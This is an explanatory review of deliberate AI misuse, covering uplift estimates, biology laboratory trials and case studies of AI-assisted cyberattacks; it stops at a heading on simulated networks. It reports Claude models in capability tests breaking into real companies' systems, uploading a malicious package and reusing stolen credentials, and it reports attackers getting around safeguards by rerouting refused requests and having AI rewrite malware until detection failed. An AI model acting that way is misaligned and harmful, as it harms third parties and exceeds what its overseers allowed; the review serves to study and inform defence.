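# Deliberate misuse of advanced AI and how researchers have responded to the warnings

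## What deliberate misuse is and how AI adds to it

Misuse of artificial intelligence is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. Examples include a fraudster cloning an executive's voice to get a payment approved, an official using a language model to search dissidents' messages, and someone asking a chatbot for help in growing a dangerous virus. The worry predates chatbots. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2018 by Miles Brundage and colleagues, described threats to digital, physical and political security. Today the worry centres on general-purpose AI, which can write, program, make images and operate a computer instead of doing one narrow job. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models.

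AI can cause harm without anyone intending it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that drew on more than 100 experts, sorts the risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. A malfunction occurs when a system behaves in ways nobody intended, such as fabricating information or writing faulty code. Systemic risks, such as lost jobs or a decline in people's habit of thinking for themselves, come from a whole society adopting the technology and can arise even when nobody misuses it and it works properly.

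Whether a case counts as misuse depends on the user's intention, and the output may look much the same either way. A companion chatbot that its developer has tuned to keep people talking can leave a user emotionally dependent on it, but this isn't misuse because nobody meant to hurt the user. A con artist who uses AI to hold the same sort of affectionate conversation in order to steal a victim's savings is misusing it.

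### Misuse and loss of control

Loss of control, in the broad sense, is harm from an AI system that acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it. Unlike deliberate misuse, it needs no malicious user, as one case shows. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during capture-the-flag tests, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models in its prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used credentials taken from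 one of them to get further into a security company's infrastructure.

If a person had done this, it would have been a crime. But it was not misuse, because nobody at Anthropic or its testing partner wanted a real company attacked. In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the match between a model's behaviour and what its developers intend. In September, it revised that judgment in a longer assessment, which added a fourth incident. Anthropic now concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real, and had pursued the task recklessly.

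An attack can be deliberate misuse even when the AI carries out most of it by itself. CircleID reported on an espionage campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, in which roughly 80–90% of the execution ran without direct human control. It still counts as misuse because human attackers launched the campaign and aimed it at about 30 organisations.

Some cases fall between misuse and loss of control. A person might instruct an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or because they believe such systems should be free of it. Bengio and colleagues discuss that possibility under loss of control, and they warn that their categories overlap. They reserve "loss of control" for systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, which is more extreme than Anthropic's incidents.

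### Threat actors

A threat actor is a person, group or state that tries to cause harm. A lone individual may have a strong motive but very little skill. Criminal groups mostly want money, while states have specialists, budgets and patience. Companies can also be threat actors. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) mentions CNN's reporting on Ghanaian employees of a disinformation-for-hire business, who worked from phones and shared a rent-free apartment.

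Misuse could also come from an insider at an AI developer, who may be able to copy a model and remove the safeguards that outsiders face. These safeguards are measures such as refusal training, filters and account bans that a developer uses to try to stop harmful use. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of a model, but they note that some developers have not publicly committed to guarding against it.

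AI helps these actors differently because they lack different things. It mainly saves time for a state that already employs good hackers, whereas it may give a loner a skill they would not otherwise have. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses a five-step scale of hacking operations, from amateur attempts to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. It excludes some pairings of attacker and target as unrealistic, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. Much of the concern about AI is that such pairings may become realistic.

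### The arithmetic of uplift

AI can change how many people are able to carry out an attack, how many of them try, how often they succeed, and how much harm a success does. Leave the harm aside for a moment, and the rest multiplies:

*expected successes a year = able people × share who try × chance of success*

AI could make successful attacks more frequent even if the average attacker becomes less skilled, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 1,000 people in the world are able to attempt a certain attack, 1 in 10,000 of them tries in a given year, and 5% of attempts succeed. That gives 0.1 attempts and 0.005 successes a year, or one success every 200 years on average. Then suppose an AI system coaches beginners through the hard steps, so that 100,000 people can make a serious attempt. The same share tries, but because the newcomers are less skilled, only 2% of attempts succeed.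 That gives 10 attempts and 0.2 successes a year, or one success every five years on average, which is forty times the earlier rate.

Similarly, in a model of AI-enabled cyberattacks from *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), AI draws in less skilled attackers at the most demanding levels of intrusion. Most of them fail, and they succeed less often than established attackers, but their extra attempts still add to the harm. At the easier levels, the number of attempts and the success rate both rise.

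*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) applies the same form of calculation, with estimates in place of invented numbers, to one narrow scenario in which a lone attacker or very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. It adds factors for the chance that a release spreads and for the deaths that follow. Righetti estimates that if future AI systems could coach people well in both laboratory work and attack planning, and nobody added new protections, the number of people able to engineer a virus would grow from about 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly probability of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1.0%. This is a sevenfold increase in risk from an elevenfold increase in people, because Righetti estimates that the people AI adds are less likely to try than trained biologists are.

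Righetti's estimates are very uncertain. The 90% range for the higher figure runs from 0.15% to 13%, and some of the inputs are little more than informed judgement. Six subject experts and five "superforecasters" reviewed the work and gave their own estimates, whose medians rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. Those figures are lower but the increase is proportionally similar, so the ratio between the two figures looks somewhat more reliable than the figures themselves.

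Cyberattacks fit the simple formula less well, since one person can attack thousands of times. Murray and colleagues therefore multiply the number of attackers by the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. They built nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to state espionage, and first estimated the risk in each without any help from AI. They then estimated how the figures would change if attackers had AI that could solve test problems of a given difficulty. The AI of 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, and no single factor dominated. Attempts succeeded more often ("efficacy uplift"), there were more of them ("volume uplift"), and attackers could reach larger, better-defended victims ("target uplift"), which can raise the damage per success. Human experts estimated AI's effect in only one scenario. For the rest, the team used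 language models playing the part of experts, and the team advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

Both calculations still start from the number of human attackers. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* suggests that if AI systems run attacks from beginning to end, the volume of attacks may depend on what the AI can do rather than on how many people are attacking.

Uplift is how much more an actor can achieve with an AI system than without it. Researchers measure it by giving some participants a model and others only existing tools, such as the internet, and comparing how well they do at a task. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools, such as a search engine, already allow. A model can give a large uplift over having no tools but add only a small marginal risk. In the invented example, suppose that search engines and older models had already made 90,000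 people able to try, with the same 2% success rate. Without the new model, there would still be 0.18 of the 0.2 expected successes a year, so its marginal risk is only 0.02 a year.

Critics complain that many warnings skip this subtraction. But the subtraction can also mislead. Bengio and colleagues point out that each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next, so each release can add an acceptable amount of risk while the total rises to a level nobody would have accepted at the start.

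### Dual use and open weights

Developers can't simply remove the dangerous abilities, because most of them are dual use, meaning they can be used for both good and harm. A model that writes working software can also write malware. One that helps a student find out why an experiment failed can also help someone find out why a weapon they are making doesn't work. Safeguards often have to distinguish between users who make the same request for different purposes.

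A developer can enforce its safeguards only while it controls the model. A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine what it produces. The weights of a closed model stay on the company's computers, where the company can filter requests, watch for abuse and ban accounts. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. This lets researchers study the model, hospitals run it without sending patient data to a third party, and speakers of a small language adapt it to their needs. But a user with some skill can also retrain it until it no longer refuses harmful requests, with nobody monitoring how it is used. The release can't be undone, because copies remain even if a hosting site takes the files down. Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones in 2025. If that gap holds, a developer's safeguards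 on a dangerous ability mostly delay misuse until an open-weight model has the same ability.

### Judging how likely a misuse is

Filling in the formula for real attacks is hard. Goldstein and Sastry propose sorting the evidence with the PPOu framework, short for plausibility, performance and observed use. For a particular AI system and a particular harmful use, it covers whether the system can serve that use at all, how well it does so, and whether people in fact use it that way.

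Evidence that a misuse is plausible comes mostly from red-teaming, in which testers act as adversaries and try to get a harmful result from the system. They can do this before release. A single success is enough to establish plausibility, though it shows only that the chance of success is above zero. Failure is much harder to interpret, because a better prompt, an added tool or further training might bring out an ability that the testers missed. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem. One team, for example, found that starting a request with "Take a deep breath" improved a model's performance. Testers who work for the developer may also have reasons not to search thoroughly.

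Performance tests assess whether the system's quality, reliability, cost and ease of use would make it worthwhile for an attacker. Researchers use standard sets of test questions, controlled experiments and cost estimates. In a field experiment that Goldstein and Sastry describe, Kreps and Kriner sent letters to 7,132 US state legislators, some written by people and some by AI. The legislators answered the AI's letters only a few percent less often, which suggests that someone could use AI-written letters to fake public opinion.

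However, AI's help has to be compared with the attacker's other options. In 2023, students at MIT got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens, which drew attention from policymakers and the press. The exercise didn't test whether the students could have done as well with Google, so it showed that misuse was plausible but gave almost no evidence about marginal risk. Ethics also limits this kind of evidence, since researchers can't give a new model to a real propaganda agency to see how much it helps. Good performance tests can help estimate two terms of the formula, the number of able people and their chance of success, but not how many would try.

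The most direct evidence of misuse comes from observed use, as recorded in AI companies' logs, the findings of journalists and investigators, and incident databases. This evidence can correct bad guesses about who the attackers will be. Goldstein and Sastry recall that in the 1980s, US government analysts feared that public encryption code would let the Soviets break into American networks. The threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide from the police. But attackers try not to leave traces, and the ones who get caught may differ from the ones who don't. If they do, collecting more reports can make the picture less accurate. Restraint with today's system is also weak evidence that people will show restraint with the next one.

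Observed use is weakest as evidence about rare disasters. At the higher rate in the invented example, 0.2 successes a year, the chance of seeing none in three years is about 55% if attacks strike independently. A few years without a success would therefore not show that the fortyfold increase hadn't happened. Fraud cases run to the thousands, so a few quiet years would be strong evidence against a large increase.

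Goldstein and Sastry acknowledge gaps in their framework. It deals mainly with people using AI, not with AI agents that carry out long tasks by themselves. It also works only on misuses that somebody has thought of. For example, nobody will test whether a synthetic voice would fool pilots unless someone first asks whether a system with that voice and a radio link could break into air traffic control channels and cause a crash.

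## Biological and chemical weapons

Biological and chemical attacks are so rare that we can learn little about the risk from a few years without one. Most of the evidence on AI's role in them therefore comes from experiments. Early experiments measured models' on-screen output. In the largest recent one, 153 beginners worked in a laboratory over eight weeks, and researchers compared those who had chatbots with those who had only the internet.

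### From intention to a working weapon

Someone who wants to make a biological or chemical weapon has to plan the attack, choose or design an agent, obtain materials and equipment, do the laboratory work, and release the agent so that it reaches people. An attacker who copies a known agent can skip the design step. A chemical agent harms only the people it reaches, so killing many people takes a large quantity, whereas a small amount of an infectious agent can spread on its own. This is one reason so much of the research concerns viruses.

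AI systems can help most with planning and design, which consist of reading, thinking and writing. They can also give advice on laboratory work, for instance on why an experiment failed, but a person still has to do that work by hand. Buying materials takes money and a willing seller, and some sellers of synthetic DNA check orders and customers first. Releasing a weapon also depends on physical conditions that a chatbot cannot control.

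An attack fails if any stage fails, so the danger from AI depends heavily on whether it eases the hard stages or the easy ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of would-be attackers produce a sound plan, one in fifty of those succeeds in the laboratory, and the other stages always work. Overall, 1% succeed. A chatbot that made every plan sound would raise this only to 2%, while one that made all the laboratory work succeed would raise it to 50%.

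The risk also depends on the kind of AI. Chatbots may help more people attempt what experts already know how to do. Biological design tools, which are specialised models that predict or propose new molecules such as proteins, may help experts make something new. The two are starting to merge. In 2023 a chatbot could give step-by-step instructions for using protein design software, but according to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, AI agents can increasingly run some of the design work themselves. This lets people use tools they couldn't have operated themselves, and it lets experts test far more designs. Not everyone has access to the best tools, though. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) describes a turn towards proprietary data. Isomorphic Labs, for example, attributed large gains in its drug-design system to data and methods that it has not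 released.

According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, lone actors mainly gain information and troubleshooting advice from AI, and still lack expertise and hands-on experience. An organised group can pool skills and equipment to act on the same information. Laboratory insiders can get around checks that would stop an outsider. States gain the least relative to their existing capabilities, but a small improvement for specialists with good facilities may matter more than a large one for a beginner.

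### A drug-discovery model run in reverse

The best-known experiment on the design stage came from chemistry. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at a small US drug-discovery company reported an experiment with their own software, which proposed molecules and scored them. The software normally penalised high predicted toxicity, but the team changed it to reward toxicity instead. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be toxic. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), an article in the magazine's Japanese edition, still had the figure in its headline, though it added that many scientists consider current protections sufficient.

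The 40,000 molecules were predictions, and the team neither made any of them nor published the list. The test showed that a tool built to avoid toxicity can be used just as easily to find toxic molecules, within hours. It did not cover the later stages of making a weapon, and an attacker has little need for a new poison because states developed effective ones decades ago. The software was also a small, specialised model that only people who understood such tools could have redirected. If AI agents can now run design software for their users, that need for expertise is the most outdated part of the experiment.

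### Plans and answers on paper

Researchers first studied chatbots' effect on written plans. In 2024 RAND, a US research institute, had 15 small teams plan a biological attack, some using the internet alone and others also using a language model. Judges rated the plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which tabulates the human trials, lists the result as no significant uplift (p = 0.64). If the models had made no difference, chance alone would have produced a gap at least this large about 64% of the time.

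OpenAI's study of the same year had 100 participants, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Some had GPT-4 as well as the internet. GPT-4 raised average accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 for the experts and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. Both studies are now out of date because they tested models from 2023. RAND's results may also partly reflect safeguards, because its model refused some of the participants' requests. OpenAI gave its experts a research version that refused less.

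By 2025, models were outscoring specialists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions, many with images, about practical problems in virology laboratories. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, recounts that OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of the expert virologists who took the test, even though the experts answered questions in their own specialties. Results also changed in trials of written work. In a controlled trial of two Claude models from 2025, participants with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high as those without a model, and those with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

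The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found much the same on its own private questions. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025. Experts averaged 44% on AISI's questions about why biology experiments go wrong, and the best models scored almost 90% higher, or a little above 80%. In mid-2025 models also overtook experts at diagnosing problems from photographs, such as contamination in a dish. Models were weaker at designing plasmids, the small rings of DNA that biologists use to carry genes. The models could find the right sequences in online databases but struggled to join them in the right order.

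AISI also asked non-experts to write instructions for recovering a virus in the laboratory. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable set compared with those who had only the internet. The effect on success rates is large, though somewhat smaller than the odds ratio suggests. If 10% succeeded with the internet alone, about 34% would succeed with the model.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, measured how much AI models helped novices on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Their 57 novices used models of the o3 and Claude Opus 4 generation and were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four task sets with an expert baseline, novices with a model outperformed experts with internet access. The models often scored higher alone than when a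 novice was using them, because the novices failed to draw out or trust answers that the models could give.

### Beginners in the laboratory

None of this shows that a beginner can do the hands-on work. Before 2026, the only hands-on trials were pilots with ten or fewer participants. Anthropic's pilot, with eight participants, found no evidence that AI improved performance. The results of another, with ten, favoured the AI group, but the trial was too small to be conclusive.

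*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the first large randomised trial of whether chatbots help novices with laboratory work, run at Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people with at most two weeks' laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus chatbots. Participants came for 39 four-hour sessions. They used harmless materials to work on five tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus. Participants were given goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right supplies from a list that included useless ones.

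The chatbots were the best then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 arriving in August. They ran without the filters that normally block content about dangerous biology. The people who judged the samples didn't know which group had made them.

Four of the 77 people with chatbots completed all three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). In the chatbot group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider and was significant. The chatbot group also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of 22 steps. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, an analysis chosen after the fact, and estimated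 that chatbots raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, calls this a positive trend.

So few people finished in either group that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The headline result therefore doesn't prove that chatbots don't help, though many people have read it that way. It does count against very large effects, which people had expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without chatbots and 40.4% with them. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Their forecasts were lower,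 at 12% and 27%, but still far too high for both groups.

Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, above any single chatbot. Over the eight weeks, people with chatbots lost confidence in them, while people without them became more convinced that a chatbot would have helped. Heavier chatbot users were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. By contrast, AISI has reported that in its own laboratory studies, novices succeeded at hard tasks with a chatbot's help and heavier users did better. But AISI gave no sample sizes or success rates for that finding, and heavier users may have done better because they were more determined.

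### Bad advice or clumsy hands

It matters whether the novices failed because they lacked skill or because they lacked good advice, since better models can fix only the advice. To find out, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, studied the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks. They looked at the DNA task, in which participants first had to choose the right pieces and the right method of joining them, a step that needs no manual skill.

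Rodriguez and colleagues found that fewer people in the chatbot group had chosen the right materials than Hong and colleagues had counted. The original count was 56 of the 60 people who requested materials, and because only 12 of the 77 people in the group finished the task, the hands-on part looked like the obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested a batch of pieces that happened to include the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Going by what people used in their last attempt, only 33 had the right pieces, and only 29 of those also had the right method. The 12 who finished are 41% of those 29, about twice the rate based on the original count.

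The chatbots had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the most damaging mistakes. The newer models also handle badly worded questions better, which matters for beginners. This is good evidence that the 2025 result understates what current models can do, though it is less clear by how much. People who picked the right pieces may have been more careful in general, so the 41% is best read as an upper limit for everyone else. Producing a finished virus also takes more than correct advice on one computational step.

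Trials of newer models have so far been small. Reflection, an AI developer, gave participants five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus, using either its own model Beam or Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift. The trial can't support that conclusion, because it had few participants and one large outlier, and its result was not statistically significant. Comparing two chatbots can also show only whether one is more dangerous than the other, not what either adds to a search engine. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

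### Tacit knowledge, materials and intention

Sceptics answer all the benchmark results with roughly the same argument. Making a weapon takes tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions don't fully convey. It also takes materials, equipment and somebody who wants to kill large numbers of people, and a chatbot supplies none of these. The laboratory trial supports their argument, because about 94% of participants didn't complete the core tasks even with a fully equipped laboratory, free supplies and models that didn't refuse. Participants also never had to set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one project, so a real attacker would face more obstacles.

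In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) reply that "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. All three are scientists at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that also took part in the reanalysis of the trial. They estimate that a beginner learns manual techniques, such as measuring small volumes, in days with a supervisor or weeks without one. Learning to follow a procedure from start to finish takes weeks to months, as does learning to recognise common failures. Learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They argue that the simplest routes to harm need only the basic skills, which schoolchildren and amateurs routinely learn.

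The dispute is about where the necessary skills lie on that scale, and the trial's results are mixed. More than half of the internet-only group managed to grow cells, which was supposed to be hard without a mentor because it depends on sterile technique and a trained eye. Almost no one managed to assemble DNA or produce the virus within eight weeks. Jia and colleagues are right that "tacit knowledge" isn't a single barrier, but their timetable is hard to reconcile with a completion rate of 5% or 6% among people who had two months of half-days in a good laboratory. Some of those who failed might have finished with six months.

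AI seems most likely to lower the barrier by helping with troubleshooting. Jia and colleagues put diagnosing failures at the slow end of their scale, and models now outscore experts on tests of this skill. A model that can recognise contamination in a photograph of a dish replaces some of what a mentor would have taught. But a test question already contains the relevant facts, while a beginner at the bench has to notice that something is wrong, photograph the right thing and ask about it. In the trial, 40% of the chatbot group never uploaded an image.

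Automation could remove the need for manual laboratory skill altogether. GovAI describes early cases in which AI plans experiments and people carry them out, and expects that models may later run laboratory work and learn from the results. NTI cites an OpenAI project in which GPT-5 controlled an autonomous laboratory to improve a method of producing proteins. For now, such laboratories belong to companies and institutes that can check what customers order. People without laboratory skills would therefore still need access to one, and preventing misuse would depend on how well the owners check orders.

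Intent is the hardest barrier to study, because no trial can recruit people who actually want to carry out a biological attack. Very few people seem to want to start an epidemic, and AI doesn't obviously change that. But attempts would still rise as more people became capable of starting one.

### Five cases from Anthropic's records

The first detailed public account of worrying biological use of AI by real people concerns trained scientists, rather than the beginners in the experiments. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases from the company's own records, without naming the institutions or countries.

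In May 2026 Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. The applicants wanted to study how a mosquito-borne virus could become more transmissible and better at escaping the immune system. They appeared to be civilians, but the work would take place at a military research institute. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. After Claude refused such requests, the platform's developer built a mechanism that sent them to a competitor's model instead. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

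A second researcher sent thousands of messages over several weeks to plan experiments on how an animal virus with pandemic potential adapts to mammals. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models limited the researcher to two of its weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic judged the help limited and mostly clerical. In the third case, a customer of a reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application in about an hour, including the hypothesis, experimental design and statistics. The project concerned genes that help a family of viruses evade the immune system. The filters allowed the work because the project's stated aim was to weaken a virus.

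The last two cases involved venoms and toxins. One researcher built a collection of venom molecules and a system for optimising them. The researcher said the goal was to find painkillers and other medicines, but the same system could produce paralysing agents. Another redesigned several toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. Anthropic's filters mostly didn't intervene, since they are meant to keep novices away from known weapons.

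Anthropic could not tell whether the research was legitimate. It writes of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm", and notes that the same work could lead to vaccines or drugs. Asking the scientists might not settle the matter, because thousands of researchers in the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme believed that their work was basic or defensive.

Anthropic based its suspicion partly on concealment, which is weaker evidence than it looks because anyone in a country the company doesn't serve has to disguise their location to use Claude, whatever they are working on. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The instruction to keep the toxins' identities vague is harder to explain innocently, though a secretive employer could be the reason. Anthropic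 doesn't consider the cases evidence of an imminent threat, but they do show that scientists with access to laboratories are using frontier models for work that could be turned to weapons. No laboratory trial of comparable size has measured how much trained scientists gain from the models.

Anthropic says its tests clearly placed Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025, well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. It can no longer give that assurance for its current models, and it has restricted a wide range of biology questions on the strongest of them.

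### Estimates of the risk

Nobody can run a trial of the whole path from intention to epidemic, so researchers have asked experts to estimate the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. According to its *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the institute asked them how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, reports that the median expert's estimate was 0.3% a year at baseline and 1.5% if language models had gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

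That fivefold rise is similar to the sevenfold rise Righetti calculated for lone attackers, which he equates to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. The similarity gives only limited support to either estimate, because both rely on expert judgement about events with almost no track record, and experts in the same field recently overestimated how well novices would do in a laboratory.

The laboratory trial allows a rough check on one of Righetti's assumptions. The sevenfold rise depends on AI raising the share of science graduates able to make a virus by ten percentage points. The trial's participants were mostly science students, and the chatbot group finished 1.4 points behind the internet group. Yet the trial's 95% interval for the core tasks extends to 2.62 times the internet group's rate of 6.6%, which would be about 17%, a gain of just over ten points. The assumption is therefore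 only just compatible with the data for the models of mid-2025, on simplified tasks with the materials provided. For those models, Righetti's estimate was probably too pessimistic. The trial does not rule it out for the models of late 2026, which give better advice on at least some of the steps where novices went wrong.

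## Cyberattacks, fraud and sexual deepfakes

Cyberattacks happen every day, so researchers can study real ones, whereas with biological weapons they must rely mostly on experiments. AI companies can see some attacks being developed on their own systems, and testers can safely let a model attack a simulated network. There is good evidence on how attackers use AI, but much weaker evidence on how much extra damage it helps them do.

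### The stages of an attack

An attacker usually begins with reconnaissance, looking for targets and their weak points, and then gets into a single account or machine. The attacker then spreads to more valuable systems, and finally steals data, demands a ransom or breaks something. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They classified the activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that divides attackers' methods into 14 tactics. Together, the accounts had used AI for all 14.

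Much of reconnaissance is reading and sorting, which AI does quickly. It can gather public information about an organisation's staff, scan for systems that face the internet, and pick out promising targets. In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic describes a criminal who used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and access keys that developers had left inside. Criminals ran searches like this before language models existed, but if they find a key to an unfamiliar system, they can now have AI work out what it gives access to.

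Attackers break into computer systems by tricking someone, using a stolen password or exploiting a software flaw. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Fred Heiding and colleagues tested the first method by sending deceptive emails to 101 volunteers. About 54% of those who received emails researched and written entirely by AI clicked the link, the same rate as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% for generic spam. Each group had only about 25 people, so the tie between AI and the experts could be due to chance, but the gap between AI and spam is too large to be explained that way.

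AI also helps attackers find software flaws. A Chinese-speaking group that Anthropic investigated had AI agents examine the software of network equipment around the clock, and one of these efforts found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. Most of the 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied used AI to prepare for attacks. Claude helped 574 of them (69%) build attack tools, nearly always malware, and about 65% used it to disguise files or code.

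Spreading through a network is harder to automate because the attacker has to react to systems that nobody has described in advance. Only 54 of the accounts (6.5%) used Claude for it. Those 54 averaged 10.5 points more than the rest on Anthropic's 100-point scale of how much concern an account deserves.

At the last stage, AI can sort through more stolen material than a person could read. It can also help cause physical damage, at least in a laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports a test that the consultancy Booz Allen ran on industrial control equipment in a laboratory isolated from the outside world. AI models met every objective in eight scenarios, and took just over 16 minutes to get from the edge of a network to the industrial controls. In a working plant, staff might notice an intruder and disconnect the equipment.

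### From assistant to operator

In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, AI carried out 80–90% of the work. Guru and colleagues gave the attackers the maximum risk score of 100, although the attackers had used only 30 catalogued techniques, about as many as dozens of accounts rated medium-risk. The attackers stood out for how they linked the techniques. They had connected Claude to freely available security-testing tools and let it run the tools, read the results and decide what to do next, so that one stage could lead to another without human involvement.

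The share of accounts rated medium-risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the study year to 56% in the second. Attackers also asked for more help with work inside victims' networks, such as listing user accounts, and less with phishing. These figures don't measure how common AI-assisted hacking is, because Anthropic included only banned accounts with enough detail to classify. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

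Anthropic's September report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. One group of Russian-speaking spies targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its methods match public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments link to Russian intelligence. The group used AI at every stage, though people still made each targeting decision. When a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote the malware until the product no longer detected it. Defenders had relied on each new detection to slow attackers down, and this rewriting threatens to make detections much quicker to evade. The group copied mailboxes from at least two makers of drone parts and took more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority.

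Other cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. One of them broke into a software company and used that access to steal data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same operation copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another intrusion, the attackers went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. They also stole victims' keys for AI services and used them to run further attacks. The victims paid for the computing, and the activity appeared to be their own, which makes it harder for an AI company to catch attackers by monitoring accounts.

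The September report also describes a lone French-speaking hacker with political motives who targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics and broke into at least 14. The hacker ran the campaign for a month using stolen AI keys, and also built a dark web site where anyone could search by name for people linked to the targeted political movement.

Anthropic concludes from such cases that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". The hacktivist is the best evidence for this, since one person did what would once have taken a team. The other cases better support the weaker claim that AI saves skilled attackers labour. The Russian group was probably a state service, and ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts. One of the Chinese-speaking hackers was a student, but had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking.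 Anthropic also chose its most notable cases, and it had no comparison group when judging how many people each would once have needed.

The larger sample seems to support Anthropic's view, because attackers' technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of their risk score (0.28). But the score includes how much the model contributed, so experts who need little help may score low. Anthropic also notes that a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. A more autonomous model lets one attacker target more victims, but it doesn't necessarily make each break-in worse.

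### Tests on simulated networks

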